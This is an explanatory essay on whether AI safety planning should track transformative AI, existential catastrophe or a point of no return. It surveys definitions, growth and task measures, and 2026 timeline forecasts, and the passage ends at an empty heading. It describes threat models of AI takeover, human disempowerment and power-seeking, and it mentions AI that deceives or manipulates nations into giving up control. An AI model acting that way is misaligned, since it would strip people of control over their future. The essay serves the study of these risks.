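# Transformative AI, existential risk and the point of no return: which should guide AI safety work

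## What "existential risk" and "transformative AI" each pick out

AI safety work is the research, engineering and policy that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the people who fund or do it have to decide which future AI to prepare for. A foundation cannot fund a defence against every imagined system, and a researcher choosing a problem needs some idea of what the dangerous systems will be able to do and how soon they will arrive.

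People in AI safety usually prepare for either transformative AI or AI that could cause an existential catastrophe. Transformative AI brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, while an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. The first term classifies systems by the size of their effect, good or bad, and the second by whether they could cause one particular kind of bad outcome. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) also focuses on outcomes, defining "AI existential safety" as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Burden et al. expect more capable and more general systems to carry more of this risk, but their definition doesn't specify a level of ability or an amount of economic change.

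### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea of existential risk with a grid that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

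This definition depends mainly on permanence. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as an endurable risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify as existential either. But a permanent loss can qualify even if nobody dies. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and names three: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

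"Humanity" here covers more than *Homo sapiens*. Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* restates his definition as the loss of the potential of humanity or its "descendants" to cause morally valuable outcomes. If people slowly evolved or engineered themselves into another species, that alone would not be a catastrophe.

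Existential risk is the risk that an existential catastrophe happens, and it depends on what people know at the time. Some of those who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known then, there was some probability of disaster.

The word "potential" is harder to pin down than it looks. One natural reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests that reading on an imaginary case. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology will very probably keep it in power until humans die out, but there is a 1 percent chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing. Greaves thinks that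 the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe all the same, and most readers will agree with her. She suggests measuring expected value instead, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is value, and p is the probabilities that the evidence supports beforehand. p_C is those probabilities adjusted for what C would bring about, and p_X is the same probabilities adjusted for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The factor α is a large fraction below one. C counts if it would reduce the value of the future by a large share of the loss that extinction would cause. Suppose that life under the regime is worth exactly as much as extinction, and that an overthrow would restore humanity's earlier prospects. The takeover then causes 99 percent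 of the loss that extinction would cause, so it counts for any α below 0.99.

The adjustment tracks what C causes, not what C would be evidence of, and this affects when we date a catastrophe. Suppose the regime secretly makes itself permanent and people find out ten years later. The discovery is terrible news but causes no further loss, so the catastrophe happened when the regime made itself permanent. Greaves also concedes that her benchmark assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad, which is contested. Some views in population ethics, and some that put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness, do not clearly support this assumption.

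### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three outcomes. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. AI takeover means AI systems seize power. Disempowerment means humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive.

Human extinction and AI takeover can each happen without the other. An engineered virus could kill everyone without any AI system seeking or seizing power, and AI systems that had seized power might leave people alive or make use of them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) compares the position of humans after such a takeover to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in the world's future even though no single person or institution rules it.

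The link between takeover and disempowerment is closer, and partly a matter of wording. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, builds disempowerment into his definition of takeover, but he then asks whether AI systems that gained great power really would disempower people, and he finds that the step needs an argument. He separates three things that "disempowerment" could mean:

- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
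- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation.

Domination always has a loser, but the capacity to get things done can grow without one. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and everyone else gains too. Most arguments that AI systems would seek power concern the capacity to get things done, so AI systems could become powerful without people becoming powerless. Bales gives the example of a system with modest goals that pays people for their labour and protects itself by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People under such a system might keep most of what makes their lives go well. He thinks large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement would become much more plausible if the system's goals reached across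 the whole world and far into the future.

Disempowerment can also happen without an AI takeover. Bales mentions that a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or that AI could make the world too complex for humans to understand or shape. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a slower process, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the job better. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people object to decisions and reverse them. Humans could remain numerous and prosperous throughout, and keep formal authority, yet eventually lose real influence.

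Extinction nearly always implies disempowerment in the broad sense, because dead people can't steer anything. Bales allows an odd exception, in which humans leave behind a plan that AI systems carry out in their absence. But extinction does not imply the disempowerment of people who are still alive, and a separate word is useful for that outcome.

Calling any of these outcomes an existential catastrophe requires a further claim. Greaves points out that even if AI replaced humanity, the future could still go well, provided the AI systems flourished or created large numbers of other beings who did. Carlsmith treats "the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe" as a separate premise. Someone could reject it by expecting any sufficiently intelligent system to come to pursue good ends. The usual reason for expecting this is that some goals are intrinsically right. Carlsmith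 thinks this is a bad reason, but he grants that humans might one day rightly choose to share power with AI. He is worried about disempowerment that nobody chose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and concludes from Bales's distinctions that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. If Bostrom's treatment of the ten-year Reich is right, a decade of AI domination followed by recovery would be one such case.

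*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws the line in the same place. It reserves "strict" loss of control for events that do the greatest damage and nobody can contain, and uses existential catastrophe to distinguish them from losses that people could still reverse.

### Four terms for ability, time and output

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The term describes an ability, so a laboratory could in principle have AGI before the outside world had changed at all.

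Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Two people with different timelines may simply have different milestones in mind.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or impact. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which progress is faster than past trends would predict, and from a concentrated one, which leaves a single actor or group far ahead. He thinks serious risks could arise without any of these.

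Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A sharp rise in its growth rate would be one sign that a transformation had begun, although output only roughly measures how much daily life has changed.

### Four possible cases

Since transformation and catastrophe are different things, there are four ways to combine them.

| | Existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
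|---|---|---|
| **AI transforms the world first** | AI systems run most of the economy and research, then permanently take control from humans | AI brings rapid growth and medical breakthroughs, and people stay in charge |
| **No prior transformation** | A narrow AI tool makes a civilisation-ending weapon easy to build, and someone uses it | AI proves useful but changes the world no more than an ordinary technology does |

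The word "prior" is needed in the lower row because extinction would itself be a bigger change than the industrial revolution. Without that word, every existential catastrophe would count as a transformation, and the lower left cell would be empty by definition.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is a good source for the upper row. It describes an AI-driven transformation that could bring astonishing prosperity but could also end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. 80,000 Hours argues that transformation would make catastrophe more likely. AI systems already in crucial economic roles would have a better chance of disempowering people, and automated research might produce new weapons faster than anyone could build protections against them. If that is right, much of the total risk is in the upper left cell.

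The same guide also describes the lower left cell. An AI system that excels at biotechnology could help people develop dangerous pathogens even if it could not trade stocks or plan a business strategy. In 2002, before such tools existed, Bostrom wrote about a "doomsday virus" that would combine long latency with high virulence. He cited Australian researchers who had set out to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Evidence that an AI tool makes a pathogen easier to build is only part of the case for an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live scattered across the world, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can often adapt, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

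Cases that don't involve a weapon can also fall into that cell. Bostrom imagined a badly programmed superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. If the first such system acted soon after its developers switched it on, there might be no measurable economic boom beforehand. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts that advanced AI could deceive and undermine humans without broadly transforming society first.

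The lower right cell has many precedents, because people have often expected more from a technology than it delivered. 80,000 Hours lists cryptocurrency and the "internet of things" among overhyped technologies. It thinks AI will be different because AI could replace flexible human labour, the main driver of past progress.

The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is the sum of the two left-hand cells. A planner who puts nearly all of that probability in the upper cell can expect to see the danger coming by watching for transformation. A planner who puts much of it in the lower cell cannot rely on that warning. In the upper right cell, the world avoids catastrophe but still goes through an upheaval as large as industrialisation. Whether safety work should prepare for that upheaval depends on what the work is for.

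People have taken three positions on what should guide AI safety work. One is to plan around the arrival of AI that transforms the world. Another is to plan around whichever systems could cause an existential catastrophe, even if they had changed the world little beforehand. The third is to plan around the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent the catastrophe. That point may come years before the catastrophe itself.

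## The case for tracking the arrival of transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed to specify which AI it meant. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave a definition that many later writers have adopted or adapted. The organisation still uses the category to divide up its work. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026) writes as a deputy director whose responsibilities include a fund called "Navigating Transformative AI".

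### Karnofsky's definition and his reasons for it

Karnofsky's rough definition, a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a detailed version. An AI system satisfies it by meeting any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
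- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs and wages concerns ability and cost, so researchers could in principle check it before anyone deployed the system widely. The other two depend partly on what happens after deployment, since nobody can credit a technology with driving a transition that hasn't happened. Karnofsky grants that neither version of the definition strictly implies the other, but he expects that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

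Karnofsky's reasons start from how Open Philanthropy chose causes. It judged importance by how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and it looked for the most extreme outcome a cause might have, even an unlikely one. In US policy, the most extreme outcomes were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that some causes should be compared with the most significant developments in history. Most causes would not match those developments, but he saw a serious possibility that AI would, and he pointed out that two transitions of this size had already happened in the last 10,000 years or so.

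Karnofsky also wanted a term that didn't measure machines against people, as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up research enormously while lacking many human abilities. He thought the benefits and risks of such a system might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Including such systems also affects the forecast, because transformative AI could then arrive by many routes, some of which don't require anyone to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

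Karnofsky defines transformative AI entirely by the size of the change it would cause, and leaves the risks of AI and ways of reducing them for other posts. He puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, and is highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1 percent.

He admits that the evidence behind the 10 percent was thin. He distrusted the available surveys because he suspected that experts had answered without much thought, and he relied mainly on long conversations with three technical advisers, all fairly junior researchers and close friends of his. He did not expect outsiders to find this convincing. But he thought a change that large deserved high priority even if it had only a one in ten chance of arriving within twenty years.

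### How large a change counts

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" still leaves room for disagreement. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, list Karnofsky's definition with three others. Dafoe's covers advanced AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Zhang and Dafoe's covers systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution. Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. These definitions don't all cover the same systems, so a superintelligence that remade the world economy would be transformative under Karnofsky's definition but not under Horowitz's.

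Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, by which they mean that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity is an example, because hospitals and trade now depend on it so heavily that trying to eliminate it would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons are another, because they permanently altered what great powers risk by going to war. Practically irreversible changes can be good or bad.

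Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define three levels of transformative AI by how much of life an AI technology could change and how extreme that change could be.

| Level | Practically irreversible change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrowly transformative** | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| **Transformative** | In most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
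| **Radically transformative** | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs on the bottom row. The word "transformative" by itself, on the middle row, means something much smaller, so readers of both works can easily confuse the two thresholds.

Irreversibility gives planners a reason to care about arrival dates, because if people can't undo a bad transition, most of the useful work has to happen beforehand. But irreversibility alone is a weak reason to prioritize something. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as a technology that the world is now very unlikely to abandon. AI would justify years of preparation because its possible effects are so broad and extreme.

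### Measuring it by growth

Forecasters need a more definite standard than a historical comparison. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy who had tried to provide one. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster.

The effect of a growth rate is easiest to see in doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in

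T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. At 3 percent a year, that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 percent it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Cotra's own round figures are 25 years and two and a half. Over a decade, an economy growing at 3 percent becomes about a third larger, while one growing at 30 percent becomes nearly fourteen times larger.

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a single model that would raise growth to 30 percent *if* many copies of it were deployed everywhere, not when growth would reach that rate. That condition matters because a company could finish such a model while the world economy was still growing at 3 percent, and growth might stay there for some time while firms reorganised their work or governments decided what to allow. Muehlhauser makes a similar allowance in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. He claims only that there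 is a decent chance the full impact would be more or less locked in by 2036, not that it would be visible by then.

Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* also separates the date transformative AI is developed from the date society changes, and suggests two reasons the interval might be short. People have been adopting new technologies faster than they used to. And if the system is an agent that acts on its own goals, the speed of change may depend on its goals and abilities, and hardly at all on human adoption.

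Cotra's version therefore avoids the mistake of waiting for growth statistics before concluding that transformative AI exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, has gone further and argued against using growth measures at all. Under Cotra's version, though, two experts could disagree about whether the same system qualifies, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown if everyone had deployed it.

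Cotra started with the brain, which her central estimate put at about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would have to be about ten times larger, used trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train, and then asked when that would become affordable. Three of her six ways of estimating the training computation gave figures from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations, and her overall estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its particular estimates were very much in flux. Her method shows that someone can reason about the date step by step, but it doesn't determine the date precisely.

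### Measuring it by tasks

In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson looked for a measure that would also cover systems on the way to full automation. He considered growth rates, such as the number of years annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent. These are easy to measure, but AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks kept output flat. He settled on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could *readily automate*, weighted by the tasks' economic value in 2020.

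"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could do so within a year if they prioritised this. "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone now doing the task, so even a very capable system would not score highly if it existed in only a few copies.

Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends at 100 percent. He estimates that AI at the starting point would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output is around $100 trillion, about half of it pays for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. His best guess is that takeoff will last three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than about four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years.

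The task measure, like Cotra's, concerns what AI could do if people used it, but it gives a percentage, such as 5 or 40 percent, instead of classing AI as transformative or not. Davidson concedes that the percentage would be hard to measure and that the economy keeps generating new tasks. He also says his framework cannot predict, among other things, when AI will understand its own situation, when it will outdo people at persuasion or deception, and when it will be able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. These abilities are among the most important to someone worried about catastrophe. Davidson thinks they probably rise along with automation, and he believes that AI at 100 percent could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But the measure doesn't show how dangerous AI would be at lower percentages.

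### What recommends the category

Cotra told Filan that the definition was meant to capture whatever could be "really intensely good or intensely bad" about progress in AI, without taking sides on other questions. People used to object that a machine might not feel or love, and others disagreed about whether advanced AI would be one program or many. A definition based on impact lets planners set those disputes aside, because a system that multiplies economic growth by ten needs preparation whatever is going on inside it.

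The same neutrality allows people to cooperate when they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one person thinks that advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a colleague thinks it has a 50 percent chance. They can share a forecast of when AI will be able to do most jobs, but not a forecast of the catastrophe, because they mostly disagree about whether it will happen at all. An economist who expects the transition to go well, but wants to help workers through it, can use the jobs forecast too. This breadth is an advantage for anyone who cares about achieving a good transition as well as avoiding a terrible one.

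A transformation should also be easier to forecast than a catastrophe. To forecast when a catastrophe will happen, one has to predict what AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will have, who will deploy them, and how well everyone else will respond. Cotra's kind of transformative AI requires predicting only the first of these, and forecasters can work from trends in computing, spending and test results. Even so, Karnofsky thought that the arrival of transformative AI had many of the features of events that are nearly impossible to forecast.

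Even a rough arrival date can change what people do. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, it could make fairly specific bets, because it probably already knew which institutions would build the system and what methods they would use. If the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, slower and broader projects would have looked better, such as working with high school students, talking to the parents of future AI researchers, or supporting long-term efforts to influence political parties. Convergence Analysis says that a century would leave a lot of time for research, whereas two years might call for immediate and drastic global action.

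I find this last argument the most persuasive, though it supports tracking dates in general more than it supports any one threshold.

### What forecasters are predicting in 2026

Half of Karnofsky's twenty years have now passed. The best-known current forecasts mostly concern what AI can do, and each uses a different milestone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, focuses on the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because AI had been improving at coding faster than they expected.

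The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the dates slightly earlier again and introduced a simpler way to estimate them. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

months = D × log₂[(U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

where U_now is today's uplift, U_end is the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder, and D is the number of months in which uplift minus one doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are 2, 20 and 5 months. The ratio is 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the answer is about 21 months, or spring 2028.

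On a steep exponential curve, uncertainty about where AI is now can matter more than the exact definition of the end point. The group's full model puts the end point nearer 32 than 20, which adds only about four months. By contrast, starting from an uplift of 1.04 today pushes the date back by almost two years, into 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which thought its own results were biased downward.

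Other forecasters have chosen broader milestones. Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) showed a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It used a demanding definition of AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

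| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or community date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, on its demanding definition | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |

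The earliest and latest dates are about 22 years apart, partly because the forecasts use different definitions. The two Metaculus questions drew similar numbers of forecasters, but their dates differ by about four years. An automated coder has to replace only one profession in one kind of company, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every desk job.

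The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so its dates should be earlier than those in an unconditional forecast. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

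But definitions can't account for most of the gap. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project has a stronger milestone too, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In most respects, this is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thinks that milestone is quite unlikely to come five or more years after the automated coder, once he accounts for the automation of hardware research. Even adding five years to Lifland's mid-2030 forecast gives 2035, more than a decade before the institute's medians.

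An older comparison suggests the same thing. Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the median from Cotra's framework, even though he used the same estimates of the computation needed for training. The difference came from other assumptions, including how much companies would spend and how much AI would speed up its own development.

None of the 2026 forecasts is directly about transformative AI. An automated coder might be an early step towards it. AI that outperformed professionals in every desk job might meet Karnofsky's condition on wages, but perhaps not the one on jobs, because so much of the world's work is physical. A planner who relies on these forecasts must also judge how far each ability is from a transformation, which the forecasters have mostly not done.

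### The complaint that the word covers everything

Many people now call AI transformative without meaning a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a Deloitte report on how AI is transforming finance and a White House statement that it is transforming American life. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds that the term's meanings range from small reorganisations of industry, which AI has already caused, to Karnofsky's definition. If the term covers every important technology, a planner learns very little from hearing that transformative AI is coming.

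Muehlhauser found that most people misunderstood Open Philanthropy's definition at first. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To show how large a change the definition requires, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

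His chart resolves the complaint for Open Philanthropy's own use of the term, but writers within AI safety have also loosened it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky later described it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", although he focused there on systems that could automate science and technology. Convergence Analysis requires only significant, irreversible changes that affect all of society, a standard that electricity would meet. Its examples include an end to scarcity, a stable dictatorship and an engineered virus that kills nearly everyone, so even a sudden catastrophe counts as a transformation.

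A planner can fix most of this by stating a threshold, such as tenfold growth, a share of tasks or one of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels. But even a clear threshold leaves very different systems in the same category. AI that makes a dictatorship permanent and AI that takes over scientific research could both be transformative, yet preparing for one would do little to help with the other. Cotra accepted that her definition was not concrete, and said that Open Philanthropy used more specific pictures when thinking about strategy, such as a single model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates many tasks.

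## The case for tracking AI that could cause an existential catastrophe

Planners can also start from the outcome they want to prevent and work back to the systems that could cause it. This too groups very different systems, such as an AI tool that helps someone build a pathogen and a system that seizes power, but anyone trying to prevent existential catastrophes has the same reason to worry about both.

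The argument for planning this way starts from how much people stand to lose. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list what AI might do for people, such as ending poverty and automating medical research, and point out that an extinct humanity would enjoy none of it. They also think that if humans die out in the next century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. Nature hasn't changed much in the last 100 centuries, and it hasn't killed everyone in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives

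(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1 percent

for the next century. Critch and Krueger treat this as roughly the most that natural causes could contribute.

### Why they named the outcome

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch recalls that safety became a respectable topic in AI research around 2015 and 2016, and that people worried about extinction began using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He isn't sure this was a mistake, because computer scientists at the time found it hard to discuss any bad effects of their work. By 2020, though, he thought the euphemism was causing confusion. He had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars wasn't really AI safety, even though it helps keep cars from crashing.

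The euphemism also hid what a piece of research was for. Critch suggests reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. The paper still makes sense as a discussion of problems such as household robots knocking over vases. That helped it reach a wide audience, but a reader could accept all of it without asking whether the work would help prevent extinction.

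Critch and Krueger limited their report to extinction, leaving out other permanent losses, because people can more easily agree on what extinction is and that it would be bad. Critch has since given another reason for the explicit wording, that existential risk is not a distant concern that people can "procrastinate" away. Krueger makes a similar point in his 2026 post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, where he objects that the once common contrast between "short-term" and "long-term" safety implied that existential risk was far off.

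People can name the outcome without thinking it likely. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped the report would be useful to people who put the risk at 1 percent and to people who put it at 30 percent. Both groups can discuss which research would help if the danger is real.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and humanity could not stop or reverse the transformation. They say this threshold for change roughly matches the one in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Read literally, theirs is higher, because it compares AI's impact with everything humans have done to the Earth, while Karnofsky's compares it with a single revolution. Prepotent AI is therefore the subset of transformative AI whose effects people could not stop or reverse.

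A transformation counts as one that people "could not undo" only if no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Electricity is practically irreversible in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, but it fails this test because humanity could still switch it off if everyone agreed to.

This strict standard leaves out AI that might lead to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every step by cooperating. Critch and Krueger call such systems "extinctive" and mostly set them aside. A planner probably shouldn't, because several of the dangers in their report, such as companies cutting corners to beat each other, come from failures to cooperate.

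Prepotence doesn't require general or human-like intelligence. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might be enough:

- *Technological autonomy*: outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers at original research.
- *Replication speed*: making copies and consuming resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.
- *Social acumen*: manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

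Technological autonomy resembles the automated scientist in Karnofsky's definition. Much narrower systems could have the other two. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. Forecasts of AGI could miss a system that is dangerous in this way.

Deployment of each kind of system would leave people with different options.

| What people have deployed | What they can still do |
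|---|---|
| **Transformative AI** | Possibly stop or reverse the change |
| **Prepotent AI** | Perhaps steer the change, but not stop it |
| **Unsurvivable AI**, which Critch and Krueger also call "misaligned prepotent AI" | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

Each category in the table contains the one below it, so the dates on which they arrive must satisfy

T_trans ≤ T_prep ≤ T_unsurvivable

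If developers released a system that was already unsurvivable, all three dates would be the same, and nobody would have seen a transformation beforehand. The dates could also be years apart, because a system can become prepotent after its release. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a company deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and the system later acquires it from an algorithm that another group publishes.

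Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to kill people because humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and moderate temperatures, while machines can operate under the sea or on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth would eventually remove something that humans need, so a prepotent system picked at random would probably be as deadly to humans as a planet picked at random.

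Developers will try to choose systems that look safe rather than pick one at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that they can't say how much risk would remain after a serious effort. Some theorists of industrial accidents expect complex, tightly connected systems to fail catastrophically, but well-run organisations have operated hazardous systems for decades without disaster. The argument from human fragility gives developers a strong reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that those precautions would fail.

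Prepotence doesn't cover every route to existential catastrophe either. Critch and Krueger leave out weapons that people might develop with AI's help, so someone who watched only for prepotent systems could miss the narrow biological tool.

### Why alignment is not the same thing

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what some person or institution wants. Krueger writes in his 2026 post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the term was invented for the hard technical problem in existential safety, which is to make a system that people can trust not to act against them. Many people now treat solving alignment and preventing existential catastrophe as the same goal.

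Krueger had argued against this in a short note in February 2023. A modest improvement in alignment might mainly make AI more useful, and so increase demand for it. Even perfect alignment might not be enough. He suggested that if everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, the world might end by noon, even though each person's new abilities would serve that person's own wishes. Governments could also reduce the risk without alignment, by coordinating to limit what anyone builds. In a talk that December, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) added that existential safety is a common good, so a company that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit and has too little incentive to invest.

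Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, shows with a calculation why making one system safe differs from making the world safe. Suppose that people carry out some risky AI operation a million times, and that each is safe with probability p, independently of the others. To be 55 percent sure that all of them are safe, we need

p^1,000,000 = 0.55

which makes p about 99.99994 percent. A level of reliability that would be superb in a product could be hopeless here.

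Critch also scored areas of research by how much they would help existential safety. He gave 8 out of 10 to making machine learning interpretable and to holding its developers accountable, but only 1 out of 10 to teaching AI what people prefer and to making it robust in unfamiliar conditions. He calls the scores entirely subjective. He scored robustness low because he thinks companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so progress on robustness mostly brings release dates forward.

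Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that AI systems much more competent than people might try to do things that nobody wants, and that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do directly reduces that danger. He and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. If a company waits until reliability reaches a fixed level, research on reliability lets it release the product sooner but doesn't make the product safer. Christiano thought companies were more likely to trade reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case the same research would make the released product more reliable.

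Christiano's argument for alignment seems right, and it is compatible with Critch's claim that alignment isn't sufficient. Critch attributes a plurality of his estimate of existential risk to problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals. The usefulness of alignment research therefore depends partly on how companies behave. *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* argues more generally that nobody can tell whether purely technical research will help unless they have a view of how people will use the results.

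### From advanced AI to catastrophe in six steps

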